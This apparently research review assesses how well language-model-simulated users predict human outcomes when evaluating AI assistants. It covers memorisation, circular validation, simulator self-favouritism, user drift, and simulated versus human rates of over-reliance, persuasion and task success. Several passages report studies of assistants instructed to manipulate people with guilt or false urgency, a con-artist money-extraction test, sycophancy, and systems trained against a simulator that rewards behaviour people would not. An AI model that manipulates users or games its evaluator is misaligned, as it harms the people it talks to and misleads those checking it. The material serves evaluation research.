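A model that predicts 92% of classic findings may have memorised many of them. Suppose it has memorised 60 of 100 published effects and gets half of the other 40 right. It will score 80% on the published effects, but only 50% on effects involving a new assistant that nobody has written about.

Testing for memory is difficult because a model can remember some parts of a study and not others. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) used an experiment in which Americans were told that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the experiment in 20 of 20 calls but never produced the published figure in the formal recall test. Recognising the study doesn't prove that the model is copying the result. It could still be copying without recalling the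 figure, since it may have learned only the direction of the finding.

Tests are more convincing when they use studies that became public only after the model was trained, as the test that GPT-4 passed did. Newer simulators need newer studies, so a benchmark of classic studies can't be used to test them this way.

### Checks that could not have failed

Suppose a team uses one model to simulate users and a second to judge whether the conversations are realistic. If both models treat it as normal for a user to stay patient through ten bad answers, the second will rate such conversations as realistic. The team could use a third model to check the second, but the third model's judgments of what is normal would also need checking, as would those of any model added after it.

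*From Plausible to Causal* (2026), a paper on simulated online communities, concludes that estimates from an unchecked simulator are valid only for the simulated world and that researchers should label them "in simulation". It considers a simulator adequate if the simulated outcome rates, with and without an intervention, approximate the real ones. To apply that standard, researchers need the real rates, which the simulation was meant to save them from measuring.

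Circularity of this kind undermines a claim only when no result could have counted against it. If a team accepts its simulator because a model with the same blind spot rated it accurate, that check could not have revealed a fault in the blind spot. But if the team uses the simulator to predict how many people an assistant will mislead, and then counts how many it does mislead, the prediction can turn out wrong however it was produced.

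Even a check against human data may be unable to fail a bad simulator. Shao and colleagues give the example of a simulator that ignores every treatment and always reports an effect of zero. They apply an equivalence test like Zerhoudi's, which passes a simulated effect if the test can show that it is within a set margin of the human one. If the human effect is 0.05 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.05, its 90% interval extends no further than 0.13 from zero. The simulator therefore passes with a margin of 0.20, and anyone could have known that before running any simulations.

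They applied this to 156 comparisons from the archive behind Ashokkumar's study. GPT-4 passed 58 of them and the useless simulator passed 72. Both passed the same 42, so those 42 are no evidence that GPT-4 responds to treatments as people do, or at all. GPT-4's other 16 passes are good evidence that it does respond to treatments. On the comparisons that the useless simulator failed, a simulator that ignored treatments but had GPT-4's random noise would be expected to pass only 1.58. The analysis was exploratory, but it shows how to separate the comparisons that tested the simulator from those that didn't.

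A similar check on Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave mixed results. The model passed three tests on people's intentions, all of which the useless simulator also passed. Its simulated respondents' beliefs about what other people think moved by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real respondents. But the model passed a preregistered test that the useless simulator fails, which checked whether the treatment's effect varied in the right direction with how wrong respondents had been beforehand.

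The best reply to the regress is therefore that one set of human outcomes ends it for the cases those outcomes cover, provided the simulator could have failed to match them. The calibration methods that Hullman and colleagues favour work this way. But each use of a model needs its own check against human evidence. The experts who reviewed the ImpactBench judge's verdicts could have disagreed with most of them, so their review was a real test of the judge, but it did not test whether the simulated users behave like people.

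### What simulation adds to a human study

Hullman and colleagues asked whether the human sample used for calibration might do just as well on its own. Schröder and colleagues report that Harding and others ask the same about any simulator that researchers must validate with human data.

The usual answer is that simulation can help researchers decide how to use a limited number of human participants, and several sceptics agree. Schröder and colleagues accept using language models for brainstorming, pilot testing and refining materials. Li and Ji would use simulated effects to screen designs for human studies. Hullman sees promise in using simulated people as economists use models, for example to explore how short-sighted negotiators might behave before studying real ones.

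A sceptic can object that this answer also relies on past agreement. The example of 200 behaviours assumed a screen that catches 70% of the harmful ones, and only earlier human data could support that figure. But the human tests that follow the screen also check whether it works. If the behaviours it flags are harmful no more often than a random selection, the team will find out, though it will have used up those tests.

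The results in *Bias Cascade* also raise doubt about whether simulating users is the best way to choose which study to run first. If a model predicts effects better than it acts them out, a team might do better to ask it for a forecast instead. That advantage may shrink for a new assistant, because the model has no classic studies of it to draw on. A team could test this by collecting both kinds of prediction before its next human trial and checking which is closer to the result.

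## Is the simulator's error the same for every system compared?

A simulator that misjudges every assistant by the same amount can still compare them, because the shared error cancels. Several studies have ranked the same systems both with simulated users and with human evidence, which can show how close simulators come to this. If the simulator's error varies a lot from system to system, the two rankings will differ.

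### What a rank correlation can hide

Researchers usually measure how closely two rankings agree with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Suppose five of ten assistants are clearly good and five are clearly bad. A simulator that always ranks every good one above every bad one, but orders each group at random, will on average score 0.76 on Spearman's rank correlation and 0.56 on Kendall's. Yet it would not help a company choose between the two best assistants.

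*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* used the same agent throughout, so its human evidence doesn't bear on rankings. Its advice that simulators suit broad comparisons of models isn't based on comparing agents.

### Rankings that mostly agree with people

In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants, either to solve a maths problem or to write a document, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the simulated conversations. When GPT-4o had only basic instructions, the Spearman correlation between the simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. When it also had a profile of each person, covering, for example, what they knew and how they wrote, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

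These correlations cover 27 groups, each of which combines an assistant with a difficulty level or a type of document. A simulator can therefore earn credit for knowing that hard problems go worse than easy ones, whichever assistant is tutoring. For documents, there was little order to reproduce, since people rated all the assistants about the same except for two small Phi-3 models. The human ratings were also noisy. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the conversation differed by more than a point 42% of the time. (According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), specially trained simulators match these human ratings better than prompted ones, but that result concerns single conversations.)

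Three other studies rank whole systems. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chat models handle upset or wary users. A simulator plays the user, keeps a running score of the user's negative emotion and trust, and grades the model by how much both improve. The human ranking comes from more than 4,000 judgments in which people talked to two anonymous models in the same scenario and chose the better one. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) compared nine film recommenders using 467 human conversations and 200 simulated ones per system. The *AutoSim* study compared search systems, using relevance judgments from assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, as its reference.

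The last column of this table gives the results among systems that are harder to tell apart. Its figures for Zhu's chat models and for the recommenders are calculated from the rankings and scores in the papers.

| Study | Systems | Agreement over all systems | Agreement over a harder subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, main simulator | 14 chat models | 0.82 (Spearman) | 0.35 among the top nine |
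| *AutoSim*, 2023 data | 12 search systems | 0.66 (Kendall) | 0.33 among the closest six |
| *AutoSim*, 2024 data | 12 search systems | 0.91 (Kendall) | 0.87 among the closest six |
| Bernard and Balog, language-model simulator | 9 recommenders | 0.37 (Kendall) | −0.10 without the top two |

Six systems make 15 pairs. On the 2023 data, AutoSim ordered 10 of them correctly, which could easily happen by chance. On the 2024 data it ordered 14 correctly, so a simulator can sometimes rank nearly tied systems well. AutoSim also made one large error in 2023, ranking a strong system 10th of 14 instead of 3rd.

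Those results are weaker evidence about simulated people than they seem. The NIST assessors judged whether a passage was relevant to a question, so the reference data doesn't include anyone's reaction to a search. Agreement didn't fall when the researchers removed the simulated user's persona and just asked the model to judge relevance. The study therefore validates a language model as a judge of passages. A team that wants to know which assistant misleads more people needs a simulator that predicts how people react, which the study didn't test.

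The same nine chat models ranked highest with the simulator and with the human judges, but in a different order. Gemini 3 Flash came 8th with the main simulator, Qwen3-Max, but 2nd with people. Kimi K2.6 came 5th with the simulator and 10th with people. From a sample of the dialogues, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people liked how Gemini put itself on the user's side ("let's figure this out together") and found it unnatural when Kimi's inner monologue appeared in its replies.

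A second simulator from another company, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made the same two mistakes, placing Gemini 3 Flash 10th and Kimi 4th. The two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93, but at only 0.82 and 0.70 with the human ranking. Part of the gap may come from the measures, since people picked the better of two models while the simulators tracked a mood. But if both simulators miss the same qualities in an assistant, they share errors that are specific to particular systems. Comparing the two simulators would not have revealed these mistakes.

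For the recommenders, all of the agreement came from two systems based on ChatGPT, which people and the simulator both ranked highest. Among the other seven systems, the simulator ordered nine pairs correctly and eleven incorrectly, with one tie.

Bernard and Balog nevertheless consider the simulator viable for comparing versions of the same system. Four of the designs came in two versions, trained on different data, and the paper reports that the simulator ordered the versions as people did for all but one design. However, the published scores also reverse the order for a second design, BARCOR, where the version people preferred scored 0.009 and the other 0.011, so the simulator matched people's order for only two of the four designs. The human order is also uncertain, since it rests on 42 to 61 conversations per system. Errors may still cancel best between similar systems, but these data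 hardly support that idea.

### Agreement with the wrong reference

A simulated ranking can also match the human one because the same labelling errors affect both. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) grades simulators partly on whether they reproduce a reference ranking of agents. When the paper applies this test, the reference ranking comes from real users' reactions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both the real and the simulated reactions as acceptance, correction, rejection and so on. If Claude mislabels a polite brush-off as acceptance, it will do so in both sets, and the error can make the two rankings look more alike.

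Even an accurate record of how satisfied users were may be the wrong reference. *GAUGE* (2026) found that satisfaction with customer-service agents was essentially unrelated to task success, so a judge can match human satisfaction and still misrank the agents on task success. Tests of sycophancy are especially vulnerable to this problem because people may well prefer the assistant that flatters them. If they do, a simulator that reproduced their preferences perfectly would rank the most sycophantic assistant first.

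### A persuader that only repeats itself

None of these studies measured manipulation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It had six persuaders try to change simulated people's minds about 27 debate propositions, such as whether social media make people stupid. Five were large language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sixth, a "naive" policy, gave no arguments and stated in every turn that the proposition was true, or that it was false.

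The persuaders faced three kinds of simulated target. The first was an ordinary prompted language model. The second was a language model whose prompt also described how the relevant beliefs were related. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs, each with a probability. This target split each message into separate arguments, updated the probabilities in response, and then had a language model write the reply.

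| Simulated target | Rank of the naive policy among six persuaders |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompted model | 2nd |
| Prompted model with a description of the beliefs | 1st |
| Bayesian network | 6th |

In one case, about internet censorship, the ordinary target's belief stayed at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 when GPT-5 argued with it, but rose to 0.92 when the naive policy repeated its one sentence. Prompted targets were also easier to move towards one side of a proposition than the other. The average gap between the two directions was 0.15 for the ordinary target and 0.24 for the one with the description, compared with 0.08 for the Bayesian network. An assistant that argued for the easier side would therefore look more persuasive than it was.

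This experiment shows that the ranking depends on the simulator. It doesn't show which ranking is right, because the human participants talked only to GPT-5, so there is no human ranking of the six persuaders. The prompted targets are probably wrong to rank bare repetition above models that are known to persuade people. But the Bayesian network responds to arguments, so its design made a persuader without any likely to come last.

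The evidence that the Bayesian network behaves more like a person is also fairly weak. GPT-5.4 rated the network's conversations at 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the prompted targets, but those ratings come from yet another language model. When Moore and colleagues had the simulators replay individual people's changes of belief, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for each of the two prompted targets.

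The naive policy is a useful check whichever ranking is right. A team comparing assistants for manipulation can add a similarly naive persuader with almost no extra work. If it ranks near the top, the simulated users are responding to something other than persuasion, and the team has little reason to trust the order of the other assistants.

### When simulator and system make the same mistakes

A simulator's error could differ between systems because the simulator is more closely related to some than to others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they come from the same developer, share an architecture or are similar in size. More accurate models were also more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve. Even two models from different companies, with no publicly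 stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

Suppose assistants A and B each give 100 wrong answers, and people accept half of them from either assistant. The simulator classifies 60 of A's wrong answers as correct, but only 30 of B's. Simulated users accept every wrong answer classified as correct and 20% of the rest, so they accept 68 of A's and 44 of B's, and A appears much more likely to cause over-reliance. If the test measured satisfaction instead, A would probably look better than B, since simulated users would more often think it was right.

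A team can check for this before running any conversations, using a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Two models answer the same questions several times. Among all pairings of their answers in which at least one is wrong, the measure is the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. If this share is much higher between the simulator and A than between the simulator and B, a comparison of over-reliance will probably be biased.

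After the conversations, the team can look for favouritism by using two simulators and subtracting twice:

[S₁(A) − S₁(B)] − [S₂(A) − S₂(B)]

S₁ and S₂ are the two simulators' scores. The true difference between A and B appears in both brackets and cancels, as does any constant error. Apart from noise, the remainder is the amount by which the simulators' system-specific errors differ.

Zhu and colleagues provide the numbers for such a test, because both of their simulators were also among the models they evaluated.

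| | Simulator Qwen3-Max | Simulator DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20.6 | 14.8 | 1487 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 | 23.3 | 1484 |
| Difference | 6.2 | −8.5 | 3 |

Each simulator rated its own model well ahead, and the double subtraction puts this favouritism at 14.7 points. The human ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a three-point gap means two models are practically tied. On the main simulator, the ten highest-ranked models span only 8.6 points, so favouritism of this size can move a model past most of the others.

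The favouritism didn't extend to other models in the simulator's family. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored lower with the Qwen simulator (17.9) than with the DeepSeek one (19.9). Models also don't always favour themselves. Dou and colleagues tested five models as raters and found no sign that any preferred its own assistant's output, although those models were rating work, not playing the user.

Favouritism isn't the only possible cause of a large difference. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 9.2 points higher with the DeepSeek simulator than with the Qwen one, about as much as DeepSeek's own model did, though nothing in the study connects MiniMax-M2.5 to DeepSeek. The double subtraction therefore detects unequal errors but doesn't show what causes them. Favouritism is the likely cause when scores are high wherever the simulator and the system match. The subtraction doesn't detect errors that both simulators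 share, such as the low scores for Gemini 3 Flash.

The calculation also needs at least two systems. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing only the simulator moved the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4o by nearly nine points. If every agent's success rate moved by the same amount, comparisons between agents would not be affected, but nobody can tell from one agent whether that would happen.

### When the assistant changes who the simulated user is

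Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulated person doesn't stay the same when experimenters send it to two different assistants. If it did, the comparison would seem to be better than an experiment with people, where chance decides who talks to which assistant, so the two groups are alike except for random differences.

A simulated person usually starts as a short description, such as "a 30-year-old man", and the model fills in the rest from context. If a fitness coach talks to him in technical terms, the model may infer that he is a serious athlete, whereas if the coach keeps things general, it may infer that he rarely exercises. The model has learned from text in which different kinds of people end up in different situations, so it infers the person from the situation. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

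Suppose 60% of athletes and 80% of inactive people would be satisfied with either coach. If the simulated man is an athlete in 70% of the technical conversations and 30% of the general ones, satisfaction will be 66% with the technical coach (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80) and 74% with the general one. The simulation would show an eight-point difference between two coaches who are equally good for everyone.

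To detect drift, the researchers borrowed a method from epidemiology called the negative control outcome, which measures something the treatment can't affect. In one experiment, they instructed an assistant to talk either favourably or unfavourably about a book or film, and the simulated user then said how likely they were to read or watch it. In separate copies of the same conversation, the researchers asked about the user's race, citizenship, political party and ideology. Talking about a book or film can't change a person's race, so if the answers differ between the two versions of the assistant, the simulated people differ too.

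The answers differed substantially overall, though not for every model. The smallest and oldest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, drifted very little in the conversations about films. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models being worse at inferring things from context, which would mean that stronger simulators drift more. But Gemma-3-4B drifted the most in a separate survey experiment, so model strength can't be the whole explanation.

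A partial remedy is to describe the person in more detail in advance. After a first round of conversations, the researchers asked the simulated users further questions, picked an answer at random from either version, and added it to the description used for both. Repeating this reduced drift for most models, but hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding general traits such as income and education sometimes made drift worse, while adding answers related to the conversation's topic helped more. The estimated effect of the assistant changed during the early rounds and then settled. Without human results for comparison, nobody knows whether it settled closer to the true effect.

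A team testing its own assistants can run the same check. Simulated users' age, politics and income will differ a little between any two samples, so the team should first measure how much they differ between two batches of conversations with assistant A. If any of these traits differs clearly more between conversations with A and conversations with B, at least some of the measured effect may come from having tested the assistants with different people.

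Fixing more of a simulated user's traits can add error if those traits are taken from past conversations. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators that learn from finished conversations, each with a label such as "easily frustrated". If the assistant in a conversation was unhelpful, the label partly describes that assistant. A simulated user with that label may then act frustrated with a new assistant that does everything right.

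In the paper's worked example, a shop's assistant can recommend one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. The simulator was trained on those conversations, labelled by whether the customer bought. A new assistant that always recommends the first item would sell to 80% of real customers, and one that always recommends the second would sell to 20%, but the simulator estimates 50% for both. Its error is −30 points for the first assistant and +30 for the second, which hides a real difference of 60 points between them.

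Tennenholtz and colleagues count the profiles in *SimulatorArena* among such practices, since GPT-4o extracted them from the real conversations. Their proofs concern simulators trained on labels, whereas the simulators in *SimulatorArena* only read the profile in a prompt, so the size of the problem there is unclear. It could have raised the correlations with human ratings, because a profile of a struggling student may partly reflect how badly the original assistant taught. The sign of this problem is that a simulated user's outcome barely changes when a much better or much worse assistant takes over. Using only traits recorded before the conversation avoids it.

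### Training a system on the simulator that scores it

Developers also use simulators to improve their systems, as with the safeguard in *EmoAgent*. A system improved with the same simulator that scores it may have an unfair advantage over systems that weren't.

Zhu and colleagues trained two small models with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, then tested them with both simulators. The ranks below place each model among the 15 in the original comparison.

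| Model | Score with the training simulator | Rank | Score with the other simulator | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | −22.4 | 15th | −23.7 | 15th |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 22.4 | 2nd | 16.6 | 10th |
| Qwen3-32B, before | 3.4 | 14th | 5.8 | 14th |
| Qwen3-32B, after | 28.7 | 1st | 18.9 | 8th |

Before training, the two simulators gave each model similar scores, so the later gap isn't only due to a Qwen simulator scoring Qwen models higher. The larger model gained 25.3 points with the simulator it trained on and 13.1 with the other, so about half of its gain carried over. About 90% of the smaller model's gain carried over. The smaller model's scores fell most from one simulator to the other in scenes that called for comfort or building rapport, where the simulators may differ in what they score as warm.

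The improvement that carried over may not be an improvement for people. The models also did better on two outside benchmarks, but language models scored those too, and all of these scoring models may give high scores to the same things. The human ranking covers only the 15 original models. Moore and colleagues give a similar warning about using simulated targets to train persuasive systems. A system trained against their ordinary prompted target could learn that repeating a claim is the best way to persuade someone.

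A team can get the same effect without training anything by trying many versions of an assistant and keeping the one with the best simulated score. Suppose 20 versions are equally good for people, and the simulator's error varies between them with a standard deviation of three points. On average, the winner will score 5.6 points above the mean, entirely because of the simulator's error.

In both situations, the warning sign is that the system's lead shrinks when the team tests it with a simulator that wasn't used to train or choose it. But the lead may persist because the new simulator shares the old one's errors, so the team should also compare the system with its nearest rival among people who have used neither. The team should repeat this comparison after each round of training, because each round gives the system another chance to learn behavior that only the simulator rewards.

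## How far do simulated estimates of susceptibility and harm miss the human figures?

Comparing assistants only requires ranking them, but deciding whether one is safe enough to release usually requires an absolute figure, such as the share of users who would act on its bad advice. A few studies have measured the same figures in both real and simulated people, covering reliance on AI answers, persuasion and success at a task. The simulated estimates often differ from the human figures by 20 points or more, with some too high and others too low.

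### Relying on an answer that sounds certain

Wang and Hu's replication of Rel-A.I. is the most direct comparison for over-reliance. In Rel-A.I., 50 people decided whether to rely on answers in five subjects after seeing only each answer's opening. The openings were confident ("I'm certain it's"), moderate ("I think it's") or hesitant ("I'm not sure it's"). Wang and Hu put the same 90 questions to seven open models. They had the smaller models choose repeatedly, and for the larger ones they recorded the probability the model gave each choice.

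This table averages the published rates over the five subjects for people and four of the models.

| Who decides | Confident opening | Moderate opening | Hesitant opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7% | 54.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistral Small | 42.9% | 33.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 72B | 35.1% | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9% | 14.5% | 1.1% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 93.4% | 93.3% | 77.0% |

Mistral Small came closest overall, missing the 15 human rates (five subjects, each with three kinds of opening) by 22.5 points on average. When the AI gave hesitant answers, the simulated people relied on it at close to the human rate. When it gave confident answers, which lead people to skip checking, they relied on it half as often as real people did.

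Phi 3.5 mini and Mistral 7B had almost the same average error, 37.8 and 38.3 points, but Phi's rate was too high in all 15 cases, while Mistral 7B's was too low in all of them. The smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, never relied on the AI.

Qwen 72B relied on confident answers about law 1.8% of the time, while people relied on them 83.3% of the time. Its rates still had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human rates, because human reliance depends mostly on the wording of the opening. A rule that predicts the human average for each kind of opening, regardless of subject, has a rank correlation of 0.94.

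The simulators also did poorly on differences between subjects. Mistral Small, the best simulator, missed these differences by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu estimate that a second human study of the same size would miss them by 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would miss them by 4.6. A team would therefore have made smaller errors by ignoring the subject than by using Mistral Small.

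Describing the simulated users in more detail had mixed results. When Wang and Hu varied how familiar users were with trivia, how often they checked answers and how much they used chat assistants, Phi's error on the rates fell from 37.8 points to 20.0, but its error on the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

None of these simulators is a frontier model, and current frontier models may do much better. The human data are also limited. Rel-A.I. did not release individual choices, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which opening went with which question, and they could not calculate how much one person's answers depend on each other. That matters for differences of a few points between subjects, but it can't explain the 44-point gap on confident answers. Even if each of the 50 people counted as a single decision, the standard error on a rate of 87% would be only about five points.

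### Changing people's minds

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) measures how far a short intervention shifts someone's attitudes to the environment. The final human sample was 1,129 American adults, who each read a fixed text or had a five-round chat with a language model that argued for greener behaviour. The researchers then ran the same procedure with 1,129 simulated participants who had the real participants' traits, and with 1,200 who had invented traits.

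The next table gives average changes, on scales converted to run from 0 to 100, for the conditions that the paper singles out.

| Measure | People | Simulated, real traits | Simulated, invented traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Self-reported behaviour | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

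On the first three measures, the simulated participants changed about 3.5 to 27 times as much as people did. Using real traits brought the figures closer to the human ones, but they were still far off.

The last row is harder to interpret because Doudkin and colleagues define the measure as reported use of single-use plastic but describe the fall as a decline in green behaviour. They also attribute the fall to a wish to look good, which makes sense only if the simulated participants were claiming to use less plastic. Either way, a five-round chat can't change how much plastic someone has been using, and real participants gave the same answer before and after it, while simulated ones changed their reports of past use.

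The researchers had also used simulation to choose the arguments. They tried seven persuasion strategies on 15,000 simulated people and kept the four that worked best, but hardly any of those four had a detectable effect on real people.

A second comparison, of how often people and models pay a con artist, is less clear than it first appears. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to get money out of another. For *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues ran a version with people as the targets. An agent built on GPT-4o asked each participant for money over six to ten turns without naming a cause, and the participant then decided whether to pay. In the control group, 32.4% paid. Fan and colleagues compare this with a success rate of up to 57% between models, from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), and suggest that tests between models may overestimate how susceptible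 people are.

The human figure is uncertain because the control group had only 34 people, 11 of whom paid, which gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 49%. The participants also knew they would not lose real money, although the researchers asked them to act as if the money were real. People may well be less willing to pay with real money.

The bigger problem is that the 57% and 32.4% figures may involve different persuaders. According to *GPT-4.5*, a blog post about the system card, GPT-4.5 scored 57% as the con artist and GPT-4o scored just 1%. If the post is right, the 32.4% of people who paid GPT-4o should be compared with that 1%, and the test between models underestimated susceptibility by 31 points. Even that comparison would not isolate the simulated victim's error, because the persuader's instructions may also have differed, making GPT-4o push harder for money in one test than in the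 other.

People's susceptibility can also change. Fan and colleagues had another group spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model being trained, to teach them how such models work. Across this scenario and two others, the agent's odds of persuading them were 42% lower than its odds of persuading the control group, who had watched a video on the history of AI. A simulator that matched one group's susceptibility would therefore have been wrong about the other's.

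### What a human estimate of manipulation takes

A single estimate from human participants can take a lot of work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest human study in this area, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then spent at least five turns talking to a model with a hidden goal of shifting that view in a particular direction. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and gave another only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that leaned the same way. Everyone rated their view again and then had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition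 or giving up part of a bonus payment for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this to everyone at the end.

The control group matters because people also change their minds when they read a card. On health, people who talked to a model that had no manipulative instructions were less likely to become firmer in their view than people who read the cards. A simulation without a control group would count everyone who became firmer as a success for the model. Akbulut and colleagues report each effect as an odds ratio comparing a model with the cards, so a company couldn't quote their result as a share of users.

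The experiments also measured how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how well it succeeds. In the policy experiments, Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. It changed more minds than the cards did under both instructions, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. So a team that counts manipulative replies to simulated users can't infer from the count how many people would be manipulated.

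Simulated participants can distort even a measure of the system's own conduct, such as how often it uses manipulative techniques. When Akbulut and colleagues generated dialogues with synthetic participants, Gemini used these techniques more often than it did with people, in both versions. The researchers think this happened because synthetic participants talk differently from people.

How often people changed their views or acted on them also varied by location, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. An estimate from British participants would have been a poor guide to how Indian participants responded, and so would a simulator tuned to match the British participants.

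The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so they measured small decisions that 10,101 participants made after one short conversation with a stranger's chatbot. Even with that many participants, the study could not establish how many people an assistant manipulates over months of use, and this remains unknown.

### Getting something done

Tests of task success have a clearer outcome. In *Lost in Simulation*, an agent built on GPT-4o served customers of an online shop, and a task counted as a success if the agent changed the right orders and gave the right information. The researchers ran 115 tasks five times each with GPT-4o as the customer. They grouped the tasks by success rate, took three from each of the six possible rates from 0% to 100%, and gave these 18 tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

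American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that had never succeeded with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on those that had succeeded 60% of the time. The errors at different levels of difficulty largely cancelled out, so the Americans' average over all 18 tasks was 45.2%, not far from the simulated average of 50%, which the selection of tasks had fixed in advance.

Part of the pattern may come from how the tasks were sorted. A task that simulated customers complete one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row and landing in the 0% group. Fresh simulated runs would put it nearer to 10%, which would shrink the gap to the human figure. The sorting seems to have been unstable. When the researchers told the simulated customers to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level.

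The error also depended on which people the simulator was standing in for, and the sorting can't explain that.

| Participants | Human success | Simulated figure of 50% is |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | about right |
| Indian participants aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 4 points too high |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 11 points too high |
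| The same group, aged 55 and over (22 people) | 33.4% | 17 points too high |

Even where the simulated and human rates agreed, the reasons for failure could differ. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones, and the agent alone in 24.5% of the human conversations and 48.9% of the simulated ones. A company that used the simulated failures to decide what to fix would probably work on the agent's errors and neglect real customers' misunderstandings.

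*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) similarly found that a simulator without extra training made too few of the mistakes that people make. The study collected 7,336 conversations in which people answered multiple-choice questions by talking to an AI. Training the simulator on some of these conversations raised the correlation between its accuracy and people's by more than 20 points on questions it had not seen, a large improvement that required running the human study first.

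The gap between simulated and human results is widest in medical advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do, using either a chatbot or any source they liked. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Simulated patients talking to the same chatbots managed 60.7%. They reproduced over half of the drop from the chatbots' success rate alone to that of people using them, but their success rate was still nearly twice that of real people.

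### Does the error have a stable sign?

Even a large error would be useful if it were always in the same direction. If simulated people always came to more harm than real ones, a simulated harm rate would be an upper bound, and an assistant that passed a test on simulated people would be safe enough for real people too. Researchers sometimes hope for this when they call a simulated harm rate conservative.

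In the comparisons so far, simulations of persuasion about the environment overstated the chatbot's influence. Simulated patients made medical chatbots look more helpful than they were, which in a safety test means understating the harm. Cooperativeness may explain both errors, since a cooperative simulated user is easy to persuade but also explains symptoms clearly and follows good advice.

Whether simulations overstate or understate the human figures also varies within one kind of outcome. For reliance, it depended on which model played the user, and for task success, it depended on how difficult the task was. Overstatement seems most common in persuasion, but even there Claude Sonnet 5.5 understated how far a message about global warming moved people's beliefs about what others think.

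There is also a mathematical reason to expect the sign to change. Take the simulated person from the earlier example, who falls for a false claim in 90% of the conversations where a real person would and in 20% of the others. If H is the share of real people who fall for it, the simulated share is

S = 0.9 × H + 0.2 × (1 − H) = 0.2 + 0.7 × H

If an assistant misleads 20% of people, the simulated figure is 34%, and if it misleads 80%, the simulated figure is 76%. The simulated and human rates are equal when the human rate, H, is about 67%. The simulated rate is too high when false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when the reverse is true. The same simulator can therefore exaggerate the harm of a fairly safe assistant and understate the harm of a dangerous one. To know which error it is making, the team needs to know roughly what the human rate is.

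Mistral Small's results are consistent with this. Its reliance was slightly higher than people's for hesitant answers, which people rarely trusted, and far lower for confident ones.

Rare harms are hard to estimate for the same reason. Suppose an assistant harms 1% of its users, and the simulator detects half of those cases. If it also wrongly detects harm in 2% of the harmless cases, the simulated rate is about 2.5%. If it does so in only 0.1% of them, the rate is about 0.6%. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the false alarm rate, which nobody could measure without a great many human cases.

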